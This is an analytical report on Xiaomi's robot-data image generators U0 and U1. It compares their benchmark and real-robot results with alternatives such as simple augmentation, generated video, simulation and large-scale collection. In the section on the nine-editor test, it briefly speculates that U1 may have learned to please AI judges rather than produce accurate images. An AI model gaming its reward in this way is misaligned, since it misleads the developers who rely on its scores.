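| 40 hours of demonstrations and 40 hours of copies from another generator | Whether U0 is better than its competitors |
| 80 hours of demonstrations, half of them on varied cloths and under varied lights | How close generated images come to real variety |

The second comparison is the most important because a program can shift the colours of a picture in a fraction of a second, whereas U0 needs several seconds for a large one. Developers routinely use such colour changes. Sidorov and colleagues report, for example, that Sber's team randomly alters the colours of the camera images in 80% of the samples when it trains its policies for simulated tasks.

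Li and colleagues don't say whether π0.5's training already included random colour changes. If it did, U0's gain was in addition to any benefit the original policies got from those changes. If it didn't, colour changes alone might have produced part of the gain with almost no extra work. They could plausibly help with a pink lamp, but they can't produce a patterned tablecloth or a spot of light on the table.

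*Augmentron* gives some reason to take simple methods seriously. It also trained π0.5 for three real tasks, and in one version a program merely distorted the parts of the image outside the robot and the task objects. The paper calls this baseline "surprisingly competitive". It also tested a mixture that replaced half of the real recordings instead of adding to them, the equal-data comparison missing from Xiaomi's test.

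The robot test also can't show which of U0's qualities mattered. Xiaomi emphasises that the camera views agree, and U0 is much better at this than GPT-Image-2. Jiang and colleagues studied whether a policy needs such agreement in its training pictures. They replayed simulated demonstrations and changed the surroundings either in the same way for both cameras or independently for each. The amount of change per camera was the same in both cases, so only the agreement between the views differed.

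Independent changes to texture and lighting had a slightly positive estimated effect on success, and even the low end of the range was a loss of only about two points. Giving the object to be grasped a different colour in each view did not clearly reduce success.

Position errors were worse. When the pictures showed the object ten centimetres from its true position, success was 3.3 points lower if the two views shifted it in different directions than if they shifted it in the same direction. In another test, the success of policies trained on correctly placed objects fell by 33.3 points when the wrist view suddenly showed the object ten centimetres from its true position.

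If the same holds for π0.5, U0's ability to keep objects in place matters more than its ability to draw the same tablecloth in three views. A simpler generator that redrew each camera image separately might then work nearly as well, if it followed the depth map. But the study used simulated tasks, two cameras and a much smaller policy, so this possibility still needs to be tested on a real robot.

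### Conditions the test left out

U0 had varied the background, lighting and textures in the training data, and the team then tested the robot under the same kinds of changes, using new cloths and lighting. This is a fair test of whether the method works as intended, but a home or factory differs from the laboratory in many other ways, including table height, camera position, object shape and clutter.

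Clutter may be the most serious omission. In the *Augmentron* test, π0.5 trained only on real recordings succeeded in 66.7% of attempts in familiar conditions and 50.7% on a reflective steel surface, but only 18.0% with unfamiliar objects present. U0's transfer can't easily prepare a policy for clutter, because the depth maps contain only the objects on the table during the recording. U1 can add objects to a scene.

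The team also changed the cloth and the lighting together, so the averages don't show whether the augmented policies performed better with patterned cloths, coloured light or both. The operator of a warehouse with constant white lighting but many different surfaces would need to know the effect of the cloth alone.

Disco lights are an extreme test, so the gain is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary room. The original policies lost more than half of their progress, so there was a lot to recover. On Sber's humanoid robot, by contrast, π0.5 completed 84.4% of instructions in familiar scenes and 76.0% with new objects or scene conditions. Halving that loss would add only about four points. The robots, tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results show that the benefit depends heavily on how difficult the new conditions are.

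Even in the familiar laboratory, neither box-packing policy completed more than two thirds of its milestones. The robot still couldn't pack the box reliably after training on forty hours of demonstrations, and redrawing the tablecloth in them couldn't teach it how. For that task, better or more varied demonstrations are probably needed more urgently than redrawn ones.

### Tests by other groups

As of early December 2026, no group outside Xiaomi appears to have published a robot test of U0's training data. Sidorov and colleagues examined U0's results most closely, but they recalculated its video score and did not train a policy on its images. In its real-robot tests, the *Augmentron* team compared its method with RoboEngine, an earlier generator, rather than with U0.

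Nobody else can repeat the test exactly without Xiaomi's demonstrations and trained policies, but a laboratory with its own robot could try the idea with the public weights. Early interest seems to have been modest. Before the September update, the model's Hugging Face page showed 13 downloads of the main weights in the previous month. That count excludes downloads from the Chinese site ModelScope and may date from the first days after release.

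A repeat of the experiment could use fewer than 40 hours of demonstrations, since Xiaomi's test of U1 used between one and eight hours per task. For five hours of demonstrations, redrawing one frame per second from each of three cameras would take 54,000 images. A single H20 chip would generate them in about three and a half days at the fastest published rate of 5.44 seconds per large image.

Running the robot would take more effort. *Augmentron* used 50 attempts for each task, policy and condition. Doing the same for Xiaomi's three tasks would reduce the estimated margin of error for the average gain from 18 points to about 8. That would be enough to confirm an effect as large as the one Xiaomi reported and to tell whether random colour changes produce most of it.

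## The successor model, Xiaomi-Robotics-U1, which edits camera images directly

U0's successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-U1 (U1), edits a robot's camera images without first reducing them to depth maps. It takes the colour images from the head and both wrist cameras along with one instruction, such as "replace the blue cloth with a wooden board", and generates three new images that should all show the same change. Xiaomi released it on 2 December 2026.

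Like U0, U1 is an autoregressive model with 34 billion parameters. Goodtech's *Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (2026) reports that Xiaomi started again from Emu3.5 instead of building on U0. U1 therefore doesn't inherit any loss of general image ability from U0's training, though its own training could have caused a similar loss.

### From depth maps to colour images

In the notation for transfer, U0 turns a recorded observation $o_t$ into $G(D(o_t), s')$, where $D$ is the depth estimator and $s'$ a full description of the new scene. U1 skips the estimator:

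$$o_t' = U(o_t,\, e)$$

Here $U$ is U1 and $e$ is the instruction, which only has to name the change. A depth map may not show the hinge of an earphone case, the label on a bottle or the edge of a thin towel, but these are visible in the colour images, so U1 can copy them. U1 probably still reproduces the finest details poorly, because it starts from Emu3.5 and so most likely uses the same image tokenizer.

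Dropping the depth map also removes a constraint. The map fixed the shapes that U0's arms and objects had to fit. Without it, U1 has to learn which parts of an image to leave unchanged. If it moves the gripper slightly while changing the cloth, the recorded action no longer matches the image.

U1 supports five types of edit. These made-up examples show when the recorded movement remains correct:

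| Edit | Example | When the recorded movement still fits |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Make the light dim and orange | If everything stays in place |
| Replace | Turn the mug into a glass | If the robot doesn't handle the mug |
| Add | Put a bowl on the table | If the bowl is out of the arm's way |
| Remove | Take away the mug | If the task doesn't involve the mug |
| Move | Shift the bottle ten centimetres left | If the robot doesn't handle the bottle and the new spot is clear |

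Adding objects is the most useful new ability for robot training, because it can prepare a policy for clutter that was not in the recording.

For the robot test, Xiaomi's researchers edited the tablecloths, lighting and clutter in the camera images but left the arms and the handled objects unchanged. The action labels are guaranteed to stay valid only if every edit works as intended, and U1's scores in the editing test suggest that many don't. Goodtech writes that the method guarantees valid labels, without this condition.

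### Scenes with a chosen arm posture

Like U0, U1 can generate a starting scene, but the user now sets the robot's posture. According to 凤凰网, the input is a scene description, along with the position and orientation of the end of each arm and how far each gripper is open. If position and orientation take three numbers each, that makes seven numbers per arm.

U0's invented scenes were unusable for imitation learning partly because they lacked joint angles. With U1, a program can calculate those angles from the requested position of each gripper. The scene still has no recorded action, and its joint state is only as accurate as U1's drawing. 凤凰网 reports no measurement of how closely the drawn arms match the requested position.

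### What the reinforcement learning rewarded

Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to improve three things: carrying out the instruction, preserving the rest of the original picture, and keeping the views consistent. 凤凰网 lists these aims without explaining how Xiaomi calculated the reward. In general, a model trained this way generates several answers to the same request, a program scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the better answers more likely. A reward with these three aims could have the form

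$$r = w_1\, r_{\text{instruction}} + w_2\, r_{\text{preservation}} + w_3\, r_{\text{views}},$$

where the weights $w$ determine how much each aim counts.

Ordinary training measures the error token by token, and most tokens in an edited picture don't change. In a 512 by 512 pixel image, a cup covering five by five patches takes up 25 of the 1,024 tokens. A model that ignored a request to remove the cup could still get about 98% of the tokens right. Scoring the whole picture on whether it follows the instruction penalises that failure directly.

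The aims also have to be balanced against one another. Returning all three images unchanged would preserve the original and keep the views consistent, but would not follow the instruction. Redrawing the whole scene could follow the instruction but move the arms from their original positions.

### The test against nine image editors

Xiaomi built a test of 336 cases from public robot datasets, as DoNews's *小米发布具身领域模型 Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (2026) reports. Each case has three camera views, and the cases together cover all five types of edit. Xiaomi compared U1 with nine general image editors, including Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. Another AI model, Gemini 4 Argon, judged the results, according to Le Fil Robotique.

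U1 scored 6.75 out of 10 for following instructions and 6.54 for consistency between views, the highest of the ten models on both. Its overall score was 6.56, compared with 6.52 for Nano Banana 2.1.

That lead of 0.04 points is far too small to establish a winner. Suppose that the difference between the two models' scores varied from case to case with a standard deviation of only half a point. The 95% margin of error would be

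$$1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{336}} \approx 0.05,$$

which is already larger than the lead. Judges' scores for single pictures usually vary more than that. The choice of judge probably didn't help U1, since Gemini comes from the same company as the runner-up. But an AI judge may reward attractive pictures over accurate ones, as Sber's researchers found with WorldArena. If Xiaomi also used a model of this kind to calculate the reward, U1 may have learned to please such judges.

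The overall score is not the plain average of the two published ones, which would be 6.65. It may include a third score, most likely for preserving the original picture, since that was the third aim of the reinforcement learning. With equal weights, U1's third score would be

$$3 \times 6.56 - 6.75 - 6.54 = 6.39.$$

DoNews reports first place only for the overall score, instructions and consistency, so another model may have been better at preservation. Alternatively, the overall score may combine the two published scores with a formula that gives a lower result when they differ. For example, the geometric mean of 9 and 4 is 6, while their ordinary average is 6.5. A separate preservation score would be the most useful for robot training, because it would show how often the arm and the handled object stay where they were.

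U0 beat GPT-Image-2 by a wide margin, but Nano Banana 2.1, a newer general editor, does almost as well as the specialised U1 when given the original photographs instead of depth maps. A team could therefore reasonably try Nano Banana 2.1 for the same job, although the robot results reported by 凤凰网 involve only U1's edits.

### Five tasks on a real robot

Xiaomi tested the edited images with its own policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, on five two-armed tasks: shelving books, boxing a phone, storing condiment bottles, bagging fruit and charging earphones. Each task had between one and eight hours of real demonstrations. Xiaomi trained one version of the policy on these alone and another on these plus copies that U1 had edited.

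In unfamiliar surroundings, the edited copies raised the average success rate from 11.1% to 82.2% and average progress from 48.3% to 93.6%. The condiment and fruit tasks had only one hour of demonstrations each, and their success rate rose from 0% to 88.9%.

Neither 凤凰网 nor DoNews gives the number of attempts, but the percentages reveal a likely one. A success rate of 88.9% is eight out of nine, and any number of attempts below 180 that gives this percentage is a multiple of nine. U0's test also had nine attempts per task, policy and condition. If Xiaomi used nine again, the results were:

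| Tasks | Demonstrations only | With edited copies |
|---|---|---|
| Condiments and fruit | 0 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Books, phone and earphones | 5 of 27 | 21 of 27 |
| All five | 5 of 45 (11.1%) | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |

With 45 attempts per policy, the 71.1-point gain would have a margin of error of about 14 points. If the policies faced only three scenes per task and all three attempts in a scene always ended the same way, the margin would grow to about 25 points. Even then, chance could not explain the gain. The scores for single tasks are much less certain. A policy that succeeds in eight of nine attempts could have a true success rate from about 57% to 98%.

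Success and progress together also show how far the robot got when it failed. If a success counts as 100% progress, the average for the failed attempts is

$$\frac{\text{progress} - \text{success}}{1 - \text{success}}.$$

This gives 42% for the original policies and 64% for the ones trained with edited copies. In unfamiliar surroundings, the original policies usually got well into a task but seldom finished it. Much of the gain therefore came from finishing tasks the robot could already start.

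凤凰网 reports results only for unfamiliar surroundings. Scores from familiar surroundings would be an important check, because a policy with only one hour of demonstrations might improve there too, simply by training on more examples.

### The smaller gain in simulation

In simulation, the edited images almost quadrupled the policy's success rate in out-of-distribution conditions, but only from 4.4% to 16.3%. Le Fil Robotique does not explain why the results differed from those on the real robot.

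Low scores are normal on some simulated tests. According to Xiaomi, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 led RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks, with an average of 13.9%, and the second-best model averaged 8.8%. If the policy also did poorly in familiar simulated conditions, better images could not have raised its score much. For example, if it scored 20% in familiar conditions, a score of 16.3% with edited images would mean that the editing had recovered most of the loss.

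The simulated tasks may also have varied in ways that U1's edits can't address, such as the position of the object the robot had to grasp. Or U1 may have made the simulated images look more like photographs, so that the policy trained on images unlike those in the test. Whatever the cause, the simulation result is a reason not to expect a 71-point gain on other tasks.

### Why U0's gain can't be compared with U1's

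The headline figures for the two models, 26.3 points for U0 and 71.1 for U1, measure different things. U0's figure is a gain in progress, and U1's is a gain in success. Measured by progress, U1's gain was 45.3 points. Even this comparison is unreliable, because Xiaomi changed almost everything else between the tests:

| | U0's test | U1's test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | π0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
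| Tasks | Earphones, towel, box | Books, phone, condiments, fruit, earphones |
| Demonstrations per task | About 40 hours | 1 to 8 hours |
| Changes in the copies | Background, lighting, textures | Tablecloths, lighting, clutter |
| Progress in new conditions | 36.9% to 63.2% | 48.3% to 93.6% |
| Success in new conditions | Not reported | 11.1% to 82.2% |

Several of these differences could have made U1's gain larger even if its images were no better. One hour of demonstrations probably contains less variety than 40 hours, so edited copies could add more. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 may have already learned many of the necessary movements from its much larger collection of earlier recordings and needed little more than practice with new surroundings. The tasks may also have been easier than U0's box-packing task, which the robot struggled with even in the familiar laboratory.

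A direct comparison would have U0 and U1 each make the same number of copies of one set of demonstrations, then train the same policy separately on each model's copies. Any laboratory with a suitable robot could do this, because the weights of both models are public.

### Speed and licence

U1 has its own fast method, ScanAR, which generates many image tokens at once by rows instead of along diagonals. Goodtech reports that ScanAR cuts the time for a 512 by 512 pixel image on an H20 chip from 57.17 to 4.37 seconds. At that speed, editing one frame per second from each of three cameras would take about 13 hours of computing for each hour of demonstrations, compared with just over a week by the standard method.

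The faster method lowers the editing score by 0.28 points. Goodtech calls this drop minimal, but it is seven times U1's lead over Nano Banana 2.1. If the overall score drops by the same amount, the fast version would score 6.28 and rank second at best.

U1's release was clearer than U0's. Xiaomi published the weights, the technical report, and the code for training and running the model on the same day, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi opens robotics model that edits training scenes across multiple cameras* (2026). The Apache 2.0 licence allows companies to use and change the model commercially if they keep the required notices. 凤凰网's list of public items doesn't include the robot demonstrations or the 336 test cases.

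### Limits that remain

U1 doesn't depend on estimated depth as U0 does, and it gives users more control over textures and small details, which addresses two problems that Li and colleagues had acknowledged. It doesn't solve the problems they described with video. 凤凰网 lists scene generation and editing among U1's abilities, but not video generation, so developers who want to continue a scene as video still need another model, such as U0's Sequence versions. Errors can still build up between the starting scene and the video.

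It is also unclear whether edits stay the same throughout a recording. Unedited parts should be steadier than in U0's pictures, because U1 can copy them from the original images. But a new patterned cloth could change from frame to frame unless U1 also receives a frame it has already edited.

Most importantly, edited demonstrations contain no new movements. The "move" edit might eventually help create them, since a program could shift a bottle ten centimetres in the images and adjust the recorded reach to match. But U1 would have to move the bottle by exactly the right distance, and the arm would also have to appear in its new position in all three views. The robot test did not include such edits.

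## Other ways to get varied robot data, and the gains they report

The robot test in *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* left open whether another method would have made π0.5 just as robust. Other groups have tried several alternatives on real robots:

| Method | What it can vary | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Simple image changes | Colours, sharpness, background | No realistic light or shadows, no new movements |
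| Restyling with a generator | Surfaces, lighting, background, sometimes objects | No new movements |
| Generated video with inferred actions | Surroundings, objects, layouts, movements | Actions may not match the video |
| Simulation | Anything the simulator can model, including movements and camera position | Appearance and contact differ from reality |
| Large-scale collection | Anything people can record | Every hour costs labour |

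The success rates below come from different robots, tasks and scoring rules, so they can't rank these methods.

### Simple changes and generated images

The cheapest method is a filter that randomly alters the brightness, contrast or hue of each recorded image. A slightly more elaborate program cuts out the robot and the objects it handles and puts another picture behind them:

$$o' = m \odot o + (1-m) \odot b$$

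Here $o$ is the recorded image and $b$ the new background, which can be a photograph, a texture or plain noise. The mask $m$ is 1 for pixels that show the robot or a task object and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The joint states and actions stay the same, as in U0's transfer.

Three studies compared such changes with generated images on the same tasks. In NVIDIA's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), a two-armed robot learned from 100 demonstrations to put an apple into a bowl. One policy used only the original images, and a second also used standard filters. A third used five copies of each demonstration made by Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a generator that redraws a video from a text description while following the edges in the original. The team then changed the objects, tablecloth, lighting and background.

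*RoboEngine* (Yuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) recorded towel folding and placing a computer mouse on a pad in one scene, then tested the robot in six others. It compared random textures with its own backgrounds, which are generated to fit the robot and objects. *Augmentron* compared its generated scenes with RoboEngine's backgrounds and with "masked noise", a term for static, coarse pixels, blur, blackout and colour changes applied outside the protected area.

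| Test | Original images only | With simple changes | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple into bowl, ten conditions | 1 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Folding a towel, four new scenes | 5 of 32 | 20 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Mouse onto pad, two new scenes | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Three tasks with unfamiliar objects nearby | 27 of 150 | 78 of 150 | RoboEngine 80, Augmentron 99 of 150 |

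The counts in the last three rows follow from the published percentages.

The generator did much better than colour filters in the apple test, while random textures came close to RoboEngine in the towel test. Much of this difference may come from the type of simple change each test used. A filter shifts the colours of the whole picture together, so the apple still lies on the same table in the same kitchen, whereas a pasted texture replaces the background around the object. Yuan and colleagues applied colour changes and cropping to all their policies, including the one that folded the towel only five times, so filters alone were not enough there either. Pasted textures would therefore be a tougher and more useful comparison for U0 than colour filters.

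In the *Augmentron* test, RoboEngine and masked noise performed about equally when unfamiliar objects were present. With 150 attempts per policy, the margin of error for a difference is about 11 percentage points. The policy trained on Augmentron's own scenes did better, but its training set was three times the size of the original, compared with twice for the other two methods. The policy that used only original images also trained for fewer steps, so it can only be compared roughly with the others.

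Pasting in a new background doesn't change the light on the robot and the towel, which matters for Xiaomi's test. U0 can redraw them under an orange lamp, with matching shadows on the table. Random textures might have prepared π0.5 for new tablecloths, but probably much less for coloured or moving light. In NVIDIA's test, the policy trained with filters failed all three attempts under an added spotlight, while the one trained with generated images succeeded twice. Three attempts are too few to measure the difference.

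Pasting also requires an accurate outline of the robot and the objects in every frame. Such outlines are easier to get with the single fixed camera that Yuan and colleagues used than with cameras on moving wrists.

### When added images did not help

Additional images do not always improve a policy and may make it worse. On the reflective steel surface in the *Augmentron* test, the policy trained only on original images succeeded in 50.7% of attempts, compared with 48.0% for masked noise and 41.3% for RoboEngine. The drop was larger on the hardest task, inserting a flower into a vase, where success in familiar conditions was 46% with only original images, 26% with masked noise and 20% with RoboEngine. The different training lengths could account for some of this, but tasks that require precision may also suffer when the images become less reliable around the target.

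More generated data did not always help. One Augmentron mixture replaced half of the real recordings, and another kept them all and added twice as many altered ones. At the same number of training steps, the policy trained on the larger mixture did better with unfamiliar objects (50.7% against 45.3%) but worse in familiar conditions (68.0% against 76.7%). That policy was still partway through a longer training schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quantity.

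### Restyling and repainting demonstrations

In *EMMA*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested DreamTransfer, a generator that works much like U0's transfer but redraws the three camera views together as video. Clothes folding is the most relevant of their three tasks because, for the other two, they redrew simulated recordings, which could also have added new movements.

With 50 real demonstrations, π0.5 folded garments of unfamiliar appearance in 11 of 40 attempts. Adding 50 redrawn copies raised this to 30 of 40. This supports Xiaomi's basic method with a different generator and robot, although Dong and colleagues varied the garment's appearance, which Xiaomi's team left unchanged in its descriptions.

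The comparison also gives some evidence on whether generated camera views need to be consistent with each other. Cosmos-Transfer1, an older NVIDIA generator, redrew each view separately. With its data, π0.5 succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, close to the 30 with DreamTransfer. The gap was wider for π0, an earlier policy from Physical Intelligence, which had 16 successes with Cosmos-Transfer1 and 26 with DreamTransfer. Consistency between views may matter more for some policies than for others, but the two generators also differ in how well they preserve depth, which may explain some of the gap.

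Dong and colleagues then varied the share of generated samples while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. Success at folding clothes rose from 10% with only real data to 65% with an equal mix of real and generated data. Raising the generated share to 75% or 90% brought no further average gain, and at 90% the robot got worse at throwing away bottles. Xiaomi's roughly equal mix is close to the best ratio in this experiment, so more copies of the same demonstrations might have added little.

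A generator can also change the objects a robot handles. *RoboDream* (Ye, Xue and colleagues, 2026) starts with a recording of a similar task from the public DROID collection. A simulator renders the robot's movement without its surroundings. The generator receives this video, a picture of an empty workspace and pictures of new objects, and adds the workspace and objects around the moving robot. The same arm movement might place a marker in a bowl in one video and a cube in a cup in another.

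With 50 real demonstrations, their robot averaged 36.3% over four tasks, counting a successful grasp without correct placement as half a success. Adding 100 repainted DROID recordings raised the average to 62.5%. Adding the same kind of recordings without repainting raised it to 45.0%, so part of the gain came from having more movements. Training on the repainted recordings alone gave 15.0%, and the benefit of adding them levelled off after about 200.

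Ye and colleagues also had operators mime the tasks with no objects on the table and painted the objects in afterwards. Collecting 50 such recordings took 55 minutes instead of two hours, because nobody had to reset the scene. The resulting policies averaged 32.5%, slightly below the 36.3% from ordinary demonstrations. This method creates new movements, but a person still has to perform them, and because the gripper closes on air, the recordings never include a cup slipping or a lid resisting. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that altered demonstrations in general can't add ways of making contact that the original recordings lack.

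### Generated demonstrations with inferred actions

A video world model can show a movement that nobody demonstrated, but an inverse dynamics model then has to estimate the actions from the frames, as in WorldArena's data-engine test. In simplified form:

$$\hat a_t = F(\hat o_t,\, \hat o_{t+1})$$

Here $\hat o_t$ and $\hat o_{t+1}$ are consecutive generated images, $F$ is the inverse dynamics model and $\hat a_t$ is the estimated action. This method estimates the actions from generated images, whereas U0's transfer pairs generated images with actions that a real robot carried out.

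Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, used this approach on a humanoid robot. They adapted a video model using 2,884 recordings of the robot picking up and placing objects in one environment. The model then generated 50 videos for each of 14 new behaviours, such as pouring water, ironing a shirt and opening a laptop. A policy trained only on the real recordings scored 11.2% on these behaviours, mostly from partial credit for grasping the right object. Training on the generated videos raised the score to 43.2%. In environments absent from the training data, the score rose from 0% to 28.5%.

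U0 and U1 have no comparable result, because both of Xiaomi's published robot tests reused recorded movements. DreamGen still needed real recordings of the same robot to train the video and inverse dynamics models, and someone had to photograph each starting scene. The generated data also lacked joint states, so the team set them to zero.

The main risk is a mismatch between the video and the estimated actions. The generated video may show an arm moving in a way the real one can't, or the inverse dynamics model may estimate the wrong actions from a good video. *RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by replaying the estimated actions in a simulator. It uses a classifier to compare the simulated movement with the generated one, and discards recordings that don't match.

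Without this check, generated data sometimes made no difference. In simulated rearrangement tasks with 1,000 demonstrations, DreamGen's method left the success rate at about 31%. With only 300 demonstrations, Kim and colleagues' more varied videos raised the average success rate over all tasks from 15.4% to 22.7%, and checking the actions raised it further to 29.3%. On a real humanoid, their full method raised the success rate with an unfamiliar object from 6.3% to 15.6%.

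Another approach, used in *VAG* (2026), is to generate the video and actions together. *VAG* reported that π0.5 succeeded in 11 of 20 real attempts after training on the generated data, compared with 7 of 20 without it. Chance could easily explain a difference of four successes. The comparison was also uneven, because the generator had learned from 131 real recordings and the comparison policy from only 20. A fairer test would have included π0.5 trained directly on those 131 recordings.

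### Simulation with random scenes

A simulator tracks the position of every object, so a planning program can calculate a movement and label it exactly. The program can create as many versions as the available computing power allows. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) used a simulator that varies lighting, camera position, table height, textures and extra objects. U0's transfer can't change the camera position or table height, because the depth maps fix both.

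*MolmoB0T* (2026) used this approach to generate 1.7 million simulated demonstrations with random rooms, objects, lights, cameras and friction. The MolmoBot policy, trained without any real robot recordings, succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real pick-and-place attempts, compared with 39.2% for a version of π0.5 with extensive real training data.

The paper attributes this gap to data, but its results suggest that the model mattered too. A second policy with the same architecture as π0, trained on the simulated data, reached only 46.5%. The gap between 79.2% and 46.5% therefore came largely from other differences, such as the underlying vision-language model. Opening doors was much harder than moving objects. The robot grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two, though hardware faults interfered with the test.

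Smaller simulation projects have had mixed results. In *AffordSim* (2026), π0.5 was the best of five policies trained only on simulated data, but it averaged a 25% success rate on a real arm and hung a mug on a rack in one of ten attempts. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), 100 simulated demonstrations gave a real humanoid a success rate of 35% on one task, close to the 40% from 100 real demonstrations.

*Real2Sem2Real* (2026) examined what to vary in the simulated scenes. From one video of a person doing a task, the team generated 2,000 robot demonstrations with different versions of the objects. Real robots trained on these did at least as well as those trained on demonstrations by human operators, and 26 to 54 percentage points better than those trained on 2,000 demonstrations that changed the object's position but always used the same object.

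When the team switched to another simulator, success at placing a mug fell from 45 to 31 of 50 attempts. The researchers think the difference in appearance mattered more than the difference in simulated contact. If so, a generator that makes simulated recordings look real could combine exact actions with better images. Dong and colleagues did this for two of their tasks.

### Collecting 100,000 hours

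The most direct alternative is to record more real-world data. On 16 July 2026, a day after announcing U0, Xiaomi announced Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a robot policy trained on more than 100,000 hours of human movements. People recorded these movements with handheld grippers fitted with tracking equipment, which capture how a hand approaches, grasps and moves an object, so no robot is needed. Xiaomi says the recordings cover more than 1,700 types of setting, including homes, shops, factories and outdoor areas.

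These recordings vary appearance, objects, layouts and movements together, and every grasp involves real contact. But they don't contain a robot's joint states, so the policy needed a second stage of training on about 10,000 hours of data, most of it from robots. The collection is also expensive, because recording 100,000 hours would take one person 50 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

To measure the benefit, Xiaomi trained versions of the policy with different amounts of handheld recordings and gave them all the same second stage. The robot then tidied sofas, stored shoes, organised tables and packed bags in unfamiliar environments with unfamiliar objects. Xiaomi reports these average success rates:

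| Handheld recordings | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points and the next 17,500 added 22, so each later hour contributed much less on average. This experiment stopped at about 20,000 hours, so it doesn't show what the remaining 80,000 added.

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also learned four new tasks from relatively few demonstrations, averaging less than ten hours per task. It succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5. On RoboCasa365, a simulated set of kitchen tasks, it scored 57.4%, while the previous best model scored 46.6%.

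Even so, restyled data remained useful after broad training. In the test of U1, which used Xiaomi-Robotics-1 as the policy, edited copies raised success in unfamiliar surroundings from 11.1% to 82.2%. Apparently, a policy that has learned from thousands of rooms can still become dependent on the one where it practises a new task, and restyling is a comparatively easy way to vary that room.
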